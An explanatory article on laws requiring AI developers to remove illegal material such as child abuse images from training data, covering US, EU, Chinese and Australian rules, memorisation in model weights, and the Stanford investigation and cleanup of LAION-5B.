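# Legal duties to remove training data, and their effect on model safety

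## What training data are, and why removing some of them may affect safety

Training data are the text, images and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Developers of large models gather most of this material from the public web, and collections of that size include material their owners have no right to keep, such as images of child sexual abuse, strangers' passports and pirated books. Several kinds of law require developers, and organisations that host datasets for others, to remove it. The issue became widely known through the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, which reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train popular image generators.

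The duties come from three areas of law. Criminal law in most countries makes it an offence simply to hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under certain conditions, privacy law lets a person demand that an organisation delete data about them. Copyright law lets the owner of a work ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies.

### How a web-scale dataset is made

Most large text datasets begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives its size as more than 250 billion pages, gathered over 18 years. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, lists nine well-known datasets derived directly from it, including C4, The Pile and FineWeb. Some models were trained mostly on Common Crawl data. It supplied more than 80% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Altemir Marinas,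 Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*. One unlawful page in the archive can therefore end up in many datasets whose makers have never been in contact with each other.

Few developers publish how they turn the archive into a finished dataset, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the text from each page, and discarded most of it.

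| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages in the snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on blocklisted sites, length, spam, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After deleting exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After deleting near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

Software then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality. The team dropped the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of it, and the rest was academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopaedias.

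Deduplication can make content harder to remove from a dataset. When near-identical pages appeared at several addresses, the Olmo team kept only the most recently crawled one. A complaint that names one address may therefore not identify the copy stored under another.

Most of these filters are meant to improve quality, although the blocklist also covers adult sites. Ettinger and colleagues looked for personal data in the academic PDFs separately. They had one language model check the first page for sensitive details and a second identify the type of document. They then decided what to remove based on whether documents of that type are meant for the public. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but this rule removes only the bank statement. The step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

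Altemir Marinas and colleagues report that hate speech and sexually explicit content persist in web data after conventional filtering. They cite earlier research that found hate speech on 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit content on about 2%. These figures are rough because that research examined only 1% of the archive's files.

Many image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the largest image datasets, DataComp CommonPool, was built. Its makers took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, downloaded the pictures, and filtered and deduplicated them, which left 12.8 billion pairs of image and text. They released a table in which each row holds a link, a caption and some technical details. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that downloads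 them from the original websites.

This design splits control over the content between the sites that host the pictures and the curators of the table. A site can delete a picture, which breaks the link. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million rows in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, some because the picture was gone and others because the site refused access, but the captions and addresses were still in the table. The curators can delete rows but not pictures. After someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION team member replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

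### From data to weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair". The weights contain no list of the training documents and no record of which document changed which weight. Even a model's developers typically cannot locate a given piece of information in it.

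After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They do this to make it follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is part of what they often call post-training, which is far cheaper than pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million at market rates. If a developer removes something from the pretraining data and wants a model that never learned from it, they have to pay most of that cost again, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models.

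A single document usually leaves only a faint trace in the weights, but sometimes a model memorises a training sequence, meaning that it gives the sequence such a high probability that it can reproduce it. In an extreme case from Lemley and Cooper's own experiments, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure produced nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The output did include the name of the book's main character, which was not in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the novel even though this procedure could not extract the text.

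Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so deduplication can help protect privacy and copyright. Beyond the effect of repetition, researchers know little about why a model memorises one text and not another.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes two further points that matter when judging whether a model still holds removed material. First, a model can produce a text without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings it had never trained on about 24% as often as endings it had trained on. A sound test therefore compares the suspect text with similar text that cannot have been in the training data. Second, a model may still hold a text that testers fail to extract, because the weights may encode it in a way that the chosen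 prompts do not reach.

### Where removed material can survive

Deleting an item from a dataset affects only that dataset, and may not remove every trace of the item even there. Near-duplicates may remain, or the caption of a deleted picture. Cooper and colleagues treat a near-duplicate as equivalent to the original when considering memorisation, because a model trained on one has in effect been trained on the other.

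Copies elsewhere are harder to delete. Hong and colleagues follow personal information from a website into a web archive, then into a table of links, then into the datasets that people download, and finally into models. Deleting the information at one stage does not delete it from the later ones. CommonPool has been downloaded more than two million times, and its contents overlap substantially with LAION-5B, so a row deleted from one may persist in the other. The same picture can also appear on several websites. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had collected the image from a second site, so deleting the original post would have left that copy online. The Stanford Internet Observatory similarly found that abuse images are hard to remove from an open dataset when no central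 body hosts the actual data.

The weights are a third place where training data may remain, and editing the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained. The law is unsettled, at least for copyright, on whether the weights contain the material. Lemley and Cooper report that a German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of protected song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. No US court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least filter its output. Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that this protection fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the filter, and conclude that controlling the training data is the main defence for such models.

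The last place, easily overlooked, is the tools used to find the material. One common tool is a list of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known illegal files. Software can use the list to spot a match without anyone looking at the picture. Another tool is a classifier, a model that sorts new items into categories such as abusive or harmless. A classifier usually learns from examples of what it has to detect, so somebody must have been allowed to hold those examples, and the classifier's weights derive from them.

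A legal duty may apply at only one of these places. A dataset host who deletes every offending row may have done all that the law requires of a host, even though copies of the rows remain on thousands of disks and a model trained on them is still in daily use.

### Producing, recognising and refusing

Discussions of "safe" models often fail to distinguish three abilities that removing training data may affect differently. For example, a model can write an insult when a user wants one for a colleague, recognise insults when a forum asks it to flag abusive comments, and refuse to write an insult.

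A model's skill at writing toxic language is weak evidence of its skill at recognizing it. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) found that toxic language written by language models was repetitive and less varied than people's. A model with this limitation may still recognize an inventive insult written by someone else.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separated learning to recognise toxic text from learning to produce it. Ordinary pretraining teaches both together, because it rewards a model for predicting every next token, including those in insults. Wang and colleagues continued training a small language model on text of which about 5% came from toxic Reddit discussions. In one version, they removed the reward for predicting the toxic words but left those words in view, so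 the model still had to use them to predict the harmless words that followed. This version wrote significantly less toxic text than one trained in the ordinary way on the same discussions, and it was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Recognition was measured with a simple classifier that read the model's internal state, so the result shows that the model held the information but not that it would have acted on it.

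Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed Olmo 3 through its training and found that its representation of moral content formed during pretraining, but the mechanism behind its refusals arose almost entirely in post-training. A model may therefore represent a request as immoral and still comply with it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to produce some kinds of output without removing its ability to do so. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared the model Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. The probability of a toxic output fell from 21.67% to 4.67% on ordinary prompts, but only from 99.50% to 79.26% on toxic ones. The test did not distinguish outright refusals from replies that were merely polite, but the results on toxic prompts leave little doubt that the tuned model could still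 be as toxic as the original.

### The central question

Training a model without harmful material could plausibly make the model either better or worse at recognising that material and refusing requests for it.

One view is that a model cannot reproduce what it was not trained on. This is true almost by definition for memorised copies, and it is why developers filter toxic and copyrighted text out of pretraining data. But a capable model will repeat almost any text that a user pastes into the prompt, as Cooper and colleagues demonstrate, and a model may also compose something new and harmful from parts that are each harmless.

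The other argument is that a model may fail to recognise material that was missing from its training data. Wang and colleagues argue that discarding risky data leaves models poorly equipped to handle risky requests. A model trained without insults might mistake one for a compliment and repeat it. Training a model to refuse risky requests does not help when it fails to recognise that a request is risky.

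Removing harmful data could make a model both less likely to produce similar material and less able to recognise it. A developer can weigh these effects when deciding whether to keep some of the insults in its training data, but must remove CSAM whatever the effect on the model. Any lost ability to recognise CSAM then has to come from another source.

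## Which laws require illegal material to be kept out of training data

Few laws directly forbid a developer to train a model on illegal material. More often the duty follows from ordinary criminal law, because a ban on possessing abuse images also applies to those in a training set. In the United States, some companies must also report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse for such reports. The European Union requires developers to describe their filtering publicly, and China has a national standard specifically for training data.

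These rules apply even if no one has complained, unlike many duties under privacy and copyright law. They vary in whom they bind and in what they require once illegal material is found.

| Place and rule | Whom it binds | Duty to search | After a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: offence of knowingly possessing CSAM | Everyone | No | Continued possession is a crime; a narrow defence covers one or two images |
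| US: reporting law | Communication services, and storage or processing services open to the public | No | Report to NCMEC and preserve the report's contents for one year |
| EU: national possession offences under a 2011 directive | Everyone | No | Depends on the member state |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Hosts of other people's content | No general duty | Remove the material promptly or risk liability |
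| EU: AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | None stated | No set procedure, but the developer must publish a description of its measures against illegal content |
| China: standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public | Yes, by sampling | Reject the source or filter the data |
| Australia: industry standard of 2024 | Higher-risk generative AI services and platforms that distribute models | No set procedure for training data | Reduce the risk that the model produces the material |

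### The US possession offence

Section 2252A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022) makes it a federal crime to knowingly possess, or knowingly access with intent to view, material that contains an image of child pornography, the statute's term for CSAM. The maximum penalty for a first offence is ten years in prison, or 20 if an image shows a prepubescent child or one under 12. Knowingly receiving or distributing the material carries at least five years. In 1998, the minimum for the possession offence fell from three images to one.

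This offence requires a person to act "knowingly", so a developer who downloads a billion pictures without knowing that one is illegal has not committed it. If a scan later identifies the picture, the developer knows about it and cannot leave it where it is. This gives developers a reason not to scan, but a limited one, because US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The statute provides a defence that is too narrow for most datasets. It covers a defendant who possessed fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave that agency access to them. The defendant must not have kept a copy or let anyone outside that agency see one, so asking a colleague for a second opinion on an image could forfeit the defence. The defence also applies only to possession, not to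 receipt or distribution.

The Stanford researchers identified more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM in LAION-5B, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). A developer who had downloaded three of those images could not have used the defence. The curators held only links and captions, and the possession offence requires an image, so the person most exposed to that charge is whoever ran the script that downloaded the files. Curators who knowingly kept such links available could still face charges under other parts of the section, which also covers advertising and promoting the material.

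### What providers must report and preserve

A second federal law, Section 2258A (U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022), applies to "providers", which include many internet companies. A provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, and NCMEC makes the report available to law enforcement. The provider decides what to include in the report, such as the image itself, when and how it arrived, and details of the person involved.

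The section does not require a provider to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. A company that never checks its training data may therefore have nothing to report until someone tells it that the data contain CSAM.

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, tightened the rules in May 2024. A provider must now preserve the contents of a report for one year, up from 90 days, and store them in line with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Repeat failures can cost the larger providers up to $1 million.

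The longer period was meant to give investigators more time. Stanford researchers had found that investigators struggled to pursue cases before the 90 days ran out, Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

### One file, several duties

Suppose a provider scans pictures it has scraped for an image generator, and one matches the hash of a known abuse image. The provider must report and preserve the picture, restrict employees' access to it, and keep it out of training. No provision lays out a procedure for datasets, but the provider can meet these seemingly contradictory duties by separating the copy it keeps as evidence from the copies it uses for work.

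The company first sends the report and may attach the picture. Under the U.S. Code, a completed report counts as a request to preserve its contents. The company must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that may give context. For a scraped picture, these would probably include the caption, the web address and the date of the crawl.

The company then moves this evidence to a secure location away from the training systems. Only employees who need the evidence to comply with the preservation rules may access it. The company can now delete the picture and its row from the working dataset, along with any duplicates and backups. Keeping the file in the training folder would satisfy the one-year rule but not the rule on access.

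The duty to preserve the contents ends after a year, but the U.S. Congress allowed providers to keep them longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation or to prevent it. This extension is weak support for training a detector on the file. Although the purpose could seem to cover such training, the limit on employees' access still applies during the longer period.

Removing a file from a dataset is therefore different from destroying it. A provider that still holds the picture is not necessarily breaking the law. To determine whether it is, an auditor would need to know whether the copy is isolated, who can open it, and when the provider made its report.

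The law protects providers that follow these rules from civil claims and criminal charges that arise from reporting and preserving the material, except in cases of misconduct. This protection does not cover training a model on the material.

### Whether a dataset host or research group is a provider

All of this applies only to providers, a term that covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system.

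A platform where anyone can upload and store a dataset fits that definition well. A university group that keeps a scraped dataset on its own servers probably does not, even if the public can download it, because the group is offering its own data and not storage space. The same reasoning would apply to a small developer who only releases model weights.

Large AI companies are harder to classify. One that runs a chatbot with messages and file uploads is likely to be a provider of that service. The reporting duty covers "any facts or circumstances" that indicate an offence, without distinguishing customers' files from files the company scraped itself. On a literal reading, such a company must report what it finds in its training data. It could argue that it was not acting as a provider when it scraped the web, but that would be risky because reporting carries immunity and wilful failure to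 report carries a large fine.

A group that is not a provider has no duty under section 2258A to report or preserve the material. It can still report voluntarily, but it has no immunity for reporting or preserving it. In 2024, the U.S. Congress extended immunity to NCMEC's contracted vendors, people who appear in the images as minors, and those people's representatives, but not to researchers who come across the material in a dataset.

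A hosting platform that reports three images must keep them as evidence for a year, but a research group that keeps the same images for the same reason has neither the provider's immunity nor the possession defence. The group best placed to examine an open dataset may therefore have the least legal protection for doing so.

### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

U.S. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (S. 2381) in July 2025 to encourage developers to check training datasets for CSAM. The bill would give NIST one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting such material. NIST would have to consult developers, universities and civil society groups, and could involve other bodies, such as NCMEC and the Department of Justice. The National Science Foundation would support research into better methods.

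The bill covers only datasets built with crawlers or scrapers for training AI. An archive of licensed photographs would normally fall outside it. The framework would apply to developers who make AI systems commercially available, whether for profit or not, and to "data collectors", people who specialise in gathering and preparing large amounts of training data. The makers of LAION-5B would probably count as data collectors. A platform that only stores other people's datasets does not clearly fit either definition.

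Courts would have to dismiss any legal claim over detecting, removing or reporting the material if the defendant had followed the framework. This immunity would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence, or anyone who had violated the federal law against producing CSAM.

The Office of Senator John Cornyn presents the bill's immunity as a guarantee that companies acting in good faith "aren't legally punished for accidentally handling CSAM". The bill's text is narrower, because it refers to a cause of action, which normally means a civil claim. The existing immunity for providers expressly includes criminal charges. A research group could therefore follow the framework exactly and still depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge it. The bill's immunity also doesn't cover preservation, so a group outside the existing law would gain no clear right to hold evidence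 while investigators decide what to do with it.

The bill has made little progress. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not expressly require developers to remove illegal content from training data, but Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, has a section where developers describe in general terms their measures for removing illegal content, such as blocklists, keyword filters and classifiers. They do not have to reveal trade secrets.

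The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. It also covers open-weight models. But a developer can satisfy it with a paragraph that doesn't let outsiders test whether the filter worked.

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes further in its transparency chapter. Its documentation form has an entry for methods of detecting unsuitable data sources, and the examples include CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and unlawfully processed personal data. Developers prepare this form for regulators, not the public. Under the copyright chapter, signatories commit to keeping their crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers.

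A separate safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It lists filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse requests as examples of possible safeguards, so signatories have some freedom to choose between them. Companies can also choose whether to sign the Code and which chapters to sign. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so xAI did not commit to completing the documentation form.

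Dataset hosts that train no models come under the Digital Services Act instead. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor what users store. A host that learns of illegal content must promptly remove it or block access to it, or the host can lose its protection from liability. If the host suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must also inform the authorities.

Each member state's criminal law governs possession of child sexual abuse material, within limits set by a 2011 EU directive. The directive applies to possession "without right", so member states can allow it for purposes such as research or law enforcement. The Commission proposed a replacement in February 2024. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2025 and asked for a new offence covering AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. Any replacement must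 pass into national law before it binds a developer, so the existing national offences are still the relevant ones. The proposed offence and the UK's offence for image generators made to produce abuse material both concern tools, and neither sets out a procedure for cleaning a dataset.

### China's standard for data and models

China sets requirements for both the data and the finished model. Two companion standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has one chapter on training data, another on the model, and an annex of assessment methods. *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) has separate requirements for pretraining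 and fine-tuning data.

The best-known thresholds come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024. Developers have to confirm the current figures in the 2025 standard, but the earlier ones show how the system works:

- Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer may not collect from that source. A second check after collection applies the same limit.
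- The developer then filters the collected data with keywords, classifiers and human checks. In a random sample of at least 4,000 items, human reviewers must find at least 96% acceptable.
- The finished model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The 5% limit applies to the source before filtering, so it does not permit a developer to train on illegal content that falls below it. "Illegal or harmful" also covers far more than CSAM, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and infringements of commercial and personal rights. A percentage makes some sense for a category that large and vague, but it would not for abuse images under US law, where a single image is enough for a crime.

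The refusal test supplements the data rules because a dataset can pass the sampling test and still contain some forbidden content. Refusals guard against the content that filtering misses. Without the limit on excessive refusals, a developer could pass by making the model decline anything near a sensitive subject.

The developer can teach a model to refuse requests for illegal material without restoring that material to the training data, for example by fine-tuning the model on such requests paired with polite refusals. This works only if the model can connect new requests with the examples it was trained on, which filtering may make harder. The refusal test would reveal that weakness if the sample included indirect requests.

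The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. It still has force because China requires many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard sets out what developers should demonstrate. *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final version added detail on keeping out personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

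### Australia's online safety standards

Australia regulates the risk that a service will produce illegal material. Its online safety standard for "designated internet services", which took effect in December 2024, covers generative AI services with a significant risk of producing high-impact material, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. It also covers platforms that distribute models.

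Providers of the higher-risk services must regularly review and test their models for that risk and adjust them in response. Cleaning the training data is one way to lower the risk, but unlike China's rules, the standard sets no maximum share of illegal content. A provider whose model still generates abuse material would have to do more, even if its dataset is clean. If the dataset contains abuse images but the model does not generate such material, the problem falls mainly under Australia's criminal law.

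### Voluntary screening or a mandatory duty

The case for voluntary screening with immunity starts from the fact that US law can discourage developers from screening their data. A scan can turn a file the developer didn't know about into one it knowingly holds. This disincentive is easier to establish than how many companies fail to screen. Senator John Cornyn's office says that many do not, citing the size of the datasets and the computing power needed to process them, but it gives no count.

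Such uncertainty also discourages people from testing AI models. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety non-profit Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more testing if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. Thorn must wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review the material. Rust-Smith was talking about testing models, but the same possession offence applies to screening datasets.

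Immunity also has drawbacks. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, heard the objection in Congress that legal protection for testing merely helps large technology companies. Another fear is that offenders would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting any protection for testers to a company's employees and contractors. The PROACTIV bill has no such limit, and a person or organisation can meet its definition of a data collector without a licence or registration.

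The main weakness of a voluntary framework is that careless developers can ignore it. The bill sets no penalty for a company that never scans its data, and the company would keep the advantage of not knowing what the data contains. A mandatory duty would remove that advantage and spread the cost of scanning across competitors. It would also protect the people in the images more consistently, since everyone who downloads a dataset can receive any image left in it.

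Opponents of a US mandate cite the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. A company that searches because the law orders it to may count as the government's agent, and courts could then exclude the evidence it finds from a prosecution. This objection is serious for compulsory scanning of private messages, but much weaker for pages that a crawler collected from the public web, because the people who posted them can hardly expect privacy.

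Practical objections are stronger. A small research group may lack access to hash lists, and the U.S. Code lets NCMEC share information from its reports with law enforcement and providers but does not generally let it share with researchers. A badly designed mandate could lead such groups to stop releasing datasets. That would leave fewer places to download illegal links, but it would make independent investigations like Stanford's harder, because outsiders cannot inspect a dataset that a company keeps private.

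The stronger case is for a narrow mandate that requires developers to check scraped images against lists of known CSAM before training, but not to judge new or ambiguous images, where errors are more likely. Even this duty would be unfair to groups that cannot obtain the lists or that risk prosecution if a scan finds a match. Congress would first have to settle access to the lists and criminal immunity, and the PROACTIV bill settles neither.

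## Finding and removing abuse images in a dataset

Hash lists let a developer search a dataset for known abuse images without viewing them, and only staff who have permission to view the material check the matches. The work runs in this order:

1. Compare every link and file hash with lists of known material, and set any match aside so that no training run can use it.
2. Send the matches to a body that may lawfully view them, such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), and let its analysts confirm or reject each one.
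3. Remove the confirmed items from the dataset, along with their captions and duplicates.
4. Report them to NCMEC or its national equivalent, with the web address and the date of the crawl.
5. Warn everyone who holds a copy of the dataset, without revealing which links led to illegal material.

US providers can't let the second step hold up the fourth for long, because of their duty to report promptly.

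### What hashes can and cannot match

Child-protection organisations compute two main kinds of hash from images their analysts have confirmed as illegal, then share the hashes instead of the images.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files always have the same hash, and two different files practically never share one by accident, so a match is close to proof that the dataset contains that exact file. But if a website has resized or compressed its copy, its hash will be completely different and the comparison will miss the image.

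A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes what a picture looks like. Similar pictures have similar hashes, and the software counts two pictures as a match if the difference between their hashes is below a threshold. A resized copy will usually match, but some unrelated pictures will too if the operator sets the threshold high.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
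|---|---|---|---|
| Link matching | The web address | Addresses already on a list | The same picture at another address |
| Cryptographic hash | The file, or a hash computed earlier | Exact copies of listed files | Copies with any change |
| Perceptual hash | The picture | Listed pictures and close variants | Heavily altered copies and all unlisted pictures |
| Classifier | The picture | Some unlisted pictures | Pictures unlike its training examples |

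Hash matching works because the same images circulate for years. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over two decades. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Few people may lawfully view the material that a match leads to. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), most US institutions may not view it even to verify it. C3P can do so under Canadian law. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and lists them, works under a memorandum of understanding with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have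 law enforcement status and view material only in a secure police facility. Most developers have no such arrangement, so they depend on one of these bodies for the second step.

### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published the best-documented search of a training dataset in December 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* combined both kinds of hash with a classifier and a search for entries similar to known ones.

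Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about how the study worked in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The study began in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act. Thiel's team sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched each picture and checked it against lists of known material, so the team never downloaded or viewed the pictures. By default the service accepted about five queries a second. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion entries in the dataset would have taken 37 years, so the team checked hundreds of thousands of entries it considered more likely to be illegal.

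C3P's analysts then reviewed the matches. The team used confirmed matches to find related entries, so a false match (Thiel's example is a photo of a toaster) would have misdirected the search. To find pictures that were on no list, the team used a classifier from Thorn and passed the highest-scoring results to C3P. Finally, it compared cryptographic hashes already in the dataset's records with a list from NCMEC.

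The study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 remained suspected rather than cleared. Even all 3,226 make up only about one in 1.8 million entries, so a casual look through the dataset would probably have found nothing.

In the report, Thiel calls the result a significant undercount. The hash lists were incomplete, the classifiers were imperfect, and the team could not see the images as they were when LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, compiled it. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If the dead links were as likely as the live ones to have led to abuse images, the true number would be about 43% higher, which fits Thiel's estimate of 30 to 50%. Thiel also told Hendrix of a "gut feeling", not based on measurement, that the total could be two to five times what the team found.

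The recommendations covered new datasets, existing ones and the companies that host them:

- Developers should check images against known lists while they assemble a dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known item this way if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. It had relied instead on keywords and its own image classifier.
- Hosts should make it easier to report and remove links. 404 Media describes a user who flagged an entry on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023.
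- Platforms should stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, that lack safeguards.
- Developers should reconsider whether to train on photographs of children at all, even harmless ones, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Existing copies were the hardest problem. Such datasets are usually stored in systems that record every change, so deleting a few thousand links would have created a public list of those links. Thiel started the project expecting to find and remove the illegal entries, but came to believe that the datasets needed to change much more or be withdrawn from public download.

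### What "cleaned" meant for Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required such data to be deleted immediately.

LAION complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act before the public knows. LAION has a good case that the same practice should apply here, since anyone could download the links in the meantime.

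LAION re-released the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) received 14 million hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the IWF and 3,114 from Thiel. It could compare these with hashes of every image in the dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to detect tampering, so it did not have to download any images.

| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| IWF | 18 |
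| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Links removed, after overlaps | 2,236 |

The number of links removed depended heavily on which lists were used. Using only the IWF's list would have removed less than 1% of these links. The two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 of the removals, so nearly half depended on hashes from Thiel's investigation. A report that a dataset "passed" hash matching should therefore name the lists and their dates.

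LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM. "Known" means known to LAION's partners by July 2024. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, so a resized copy of a listed image could have stayed in unless the resized version was also on a list. At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records. Some of those files may have changed between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and Thiel's scan later that year.

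LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of illegal links and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. Many of the 2,236 links are certainly dead, about 1,228 by LAION's estimate. The figure is a reasonable upper bound on working links to material that the partners had listed, but it does not limit how much unlisted or altered material the dataset held, which was the subject of Thiel's higher guess.

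LAION reduced that risk with a second, much broader cut, removing about 65 million entries that its classifier scores and caption filters flagged as suspicious. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out about 176 million, including most adult content.

The broad cut also lets research groups clean their old copies without a public list of the illegal links. A group that still has the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new version. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because LAION removed roughly 29,000 other entries for each illegal one. Any group can use this method because it needs no confidential list, but LAION can't make the holders of old copies use it.

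### Why classifiers do not come first

LAION concluded from its review that the best current filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep abuse images out of web-scale data. With so many images to check, even a very accurate classifier makes a large number of errors.

Suppose that a dataset of 5.85 billion images contains 3,000 illegal ones. A classifier catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the lawful ones. (These accuracy figures are invented for the example.)

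| | Illegal images | Lawful images |
|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 3,000 | 5,849,997,000 |
| Flagged | 2,700 | 5,849,997 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 5,844,147,003 |

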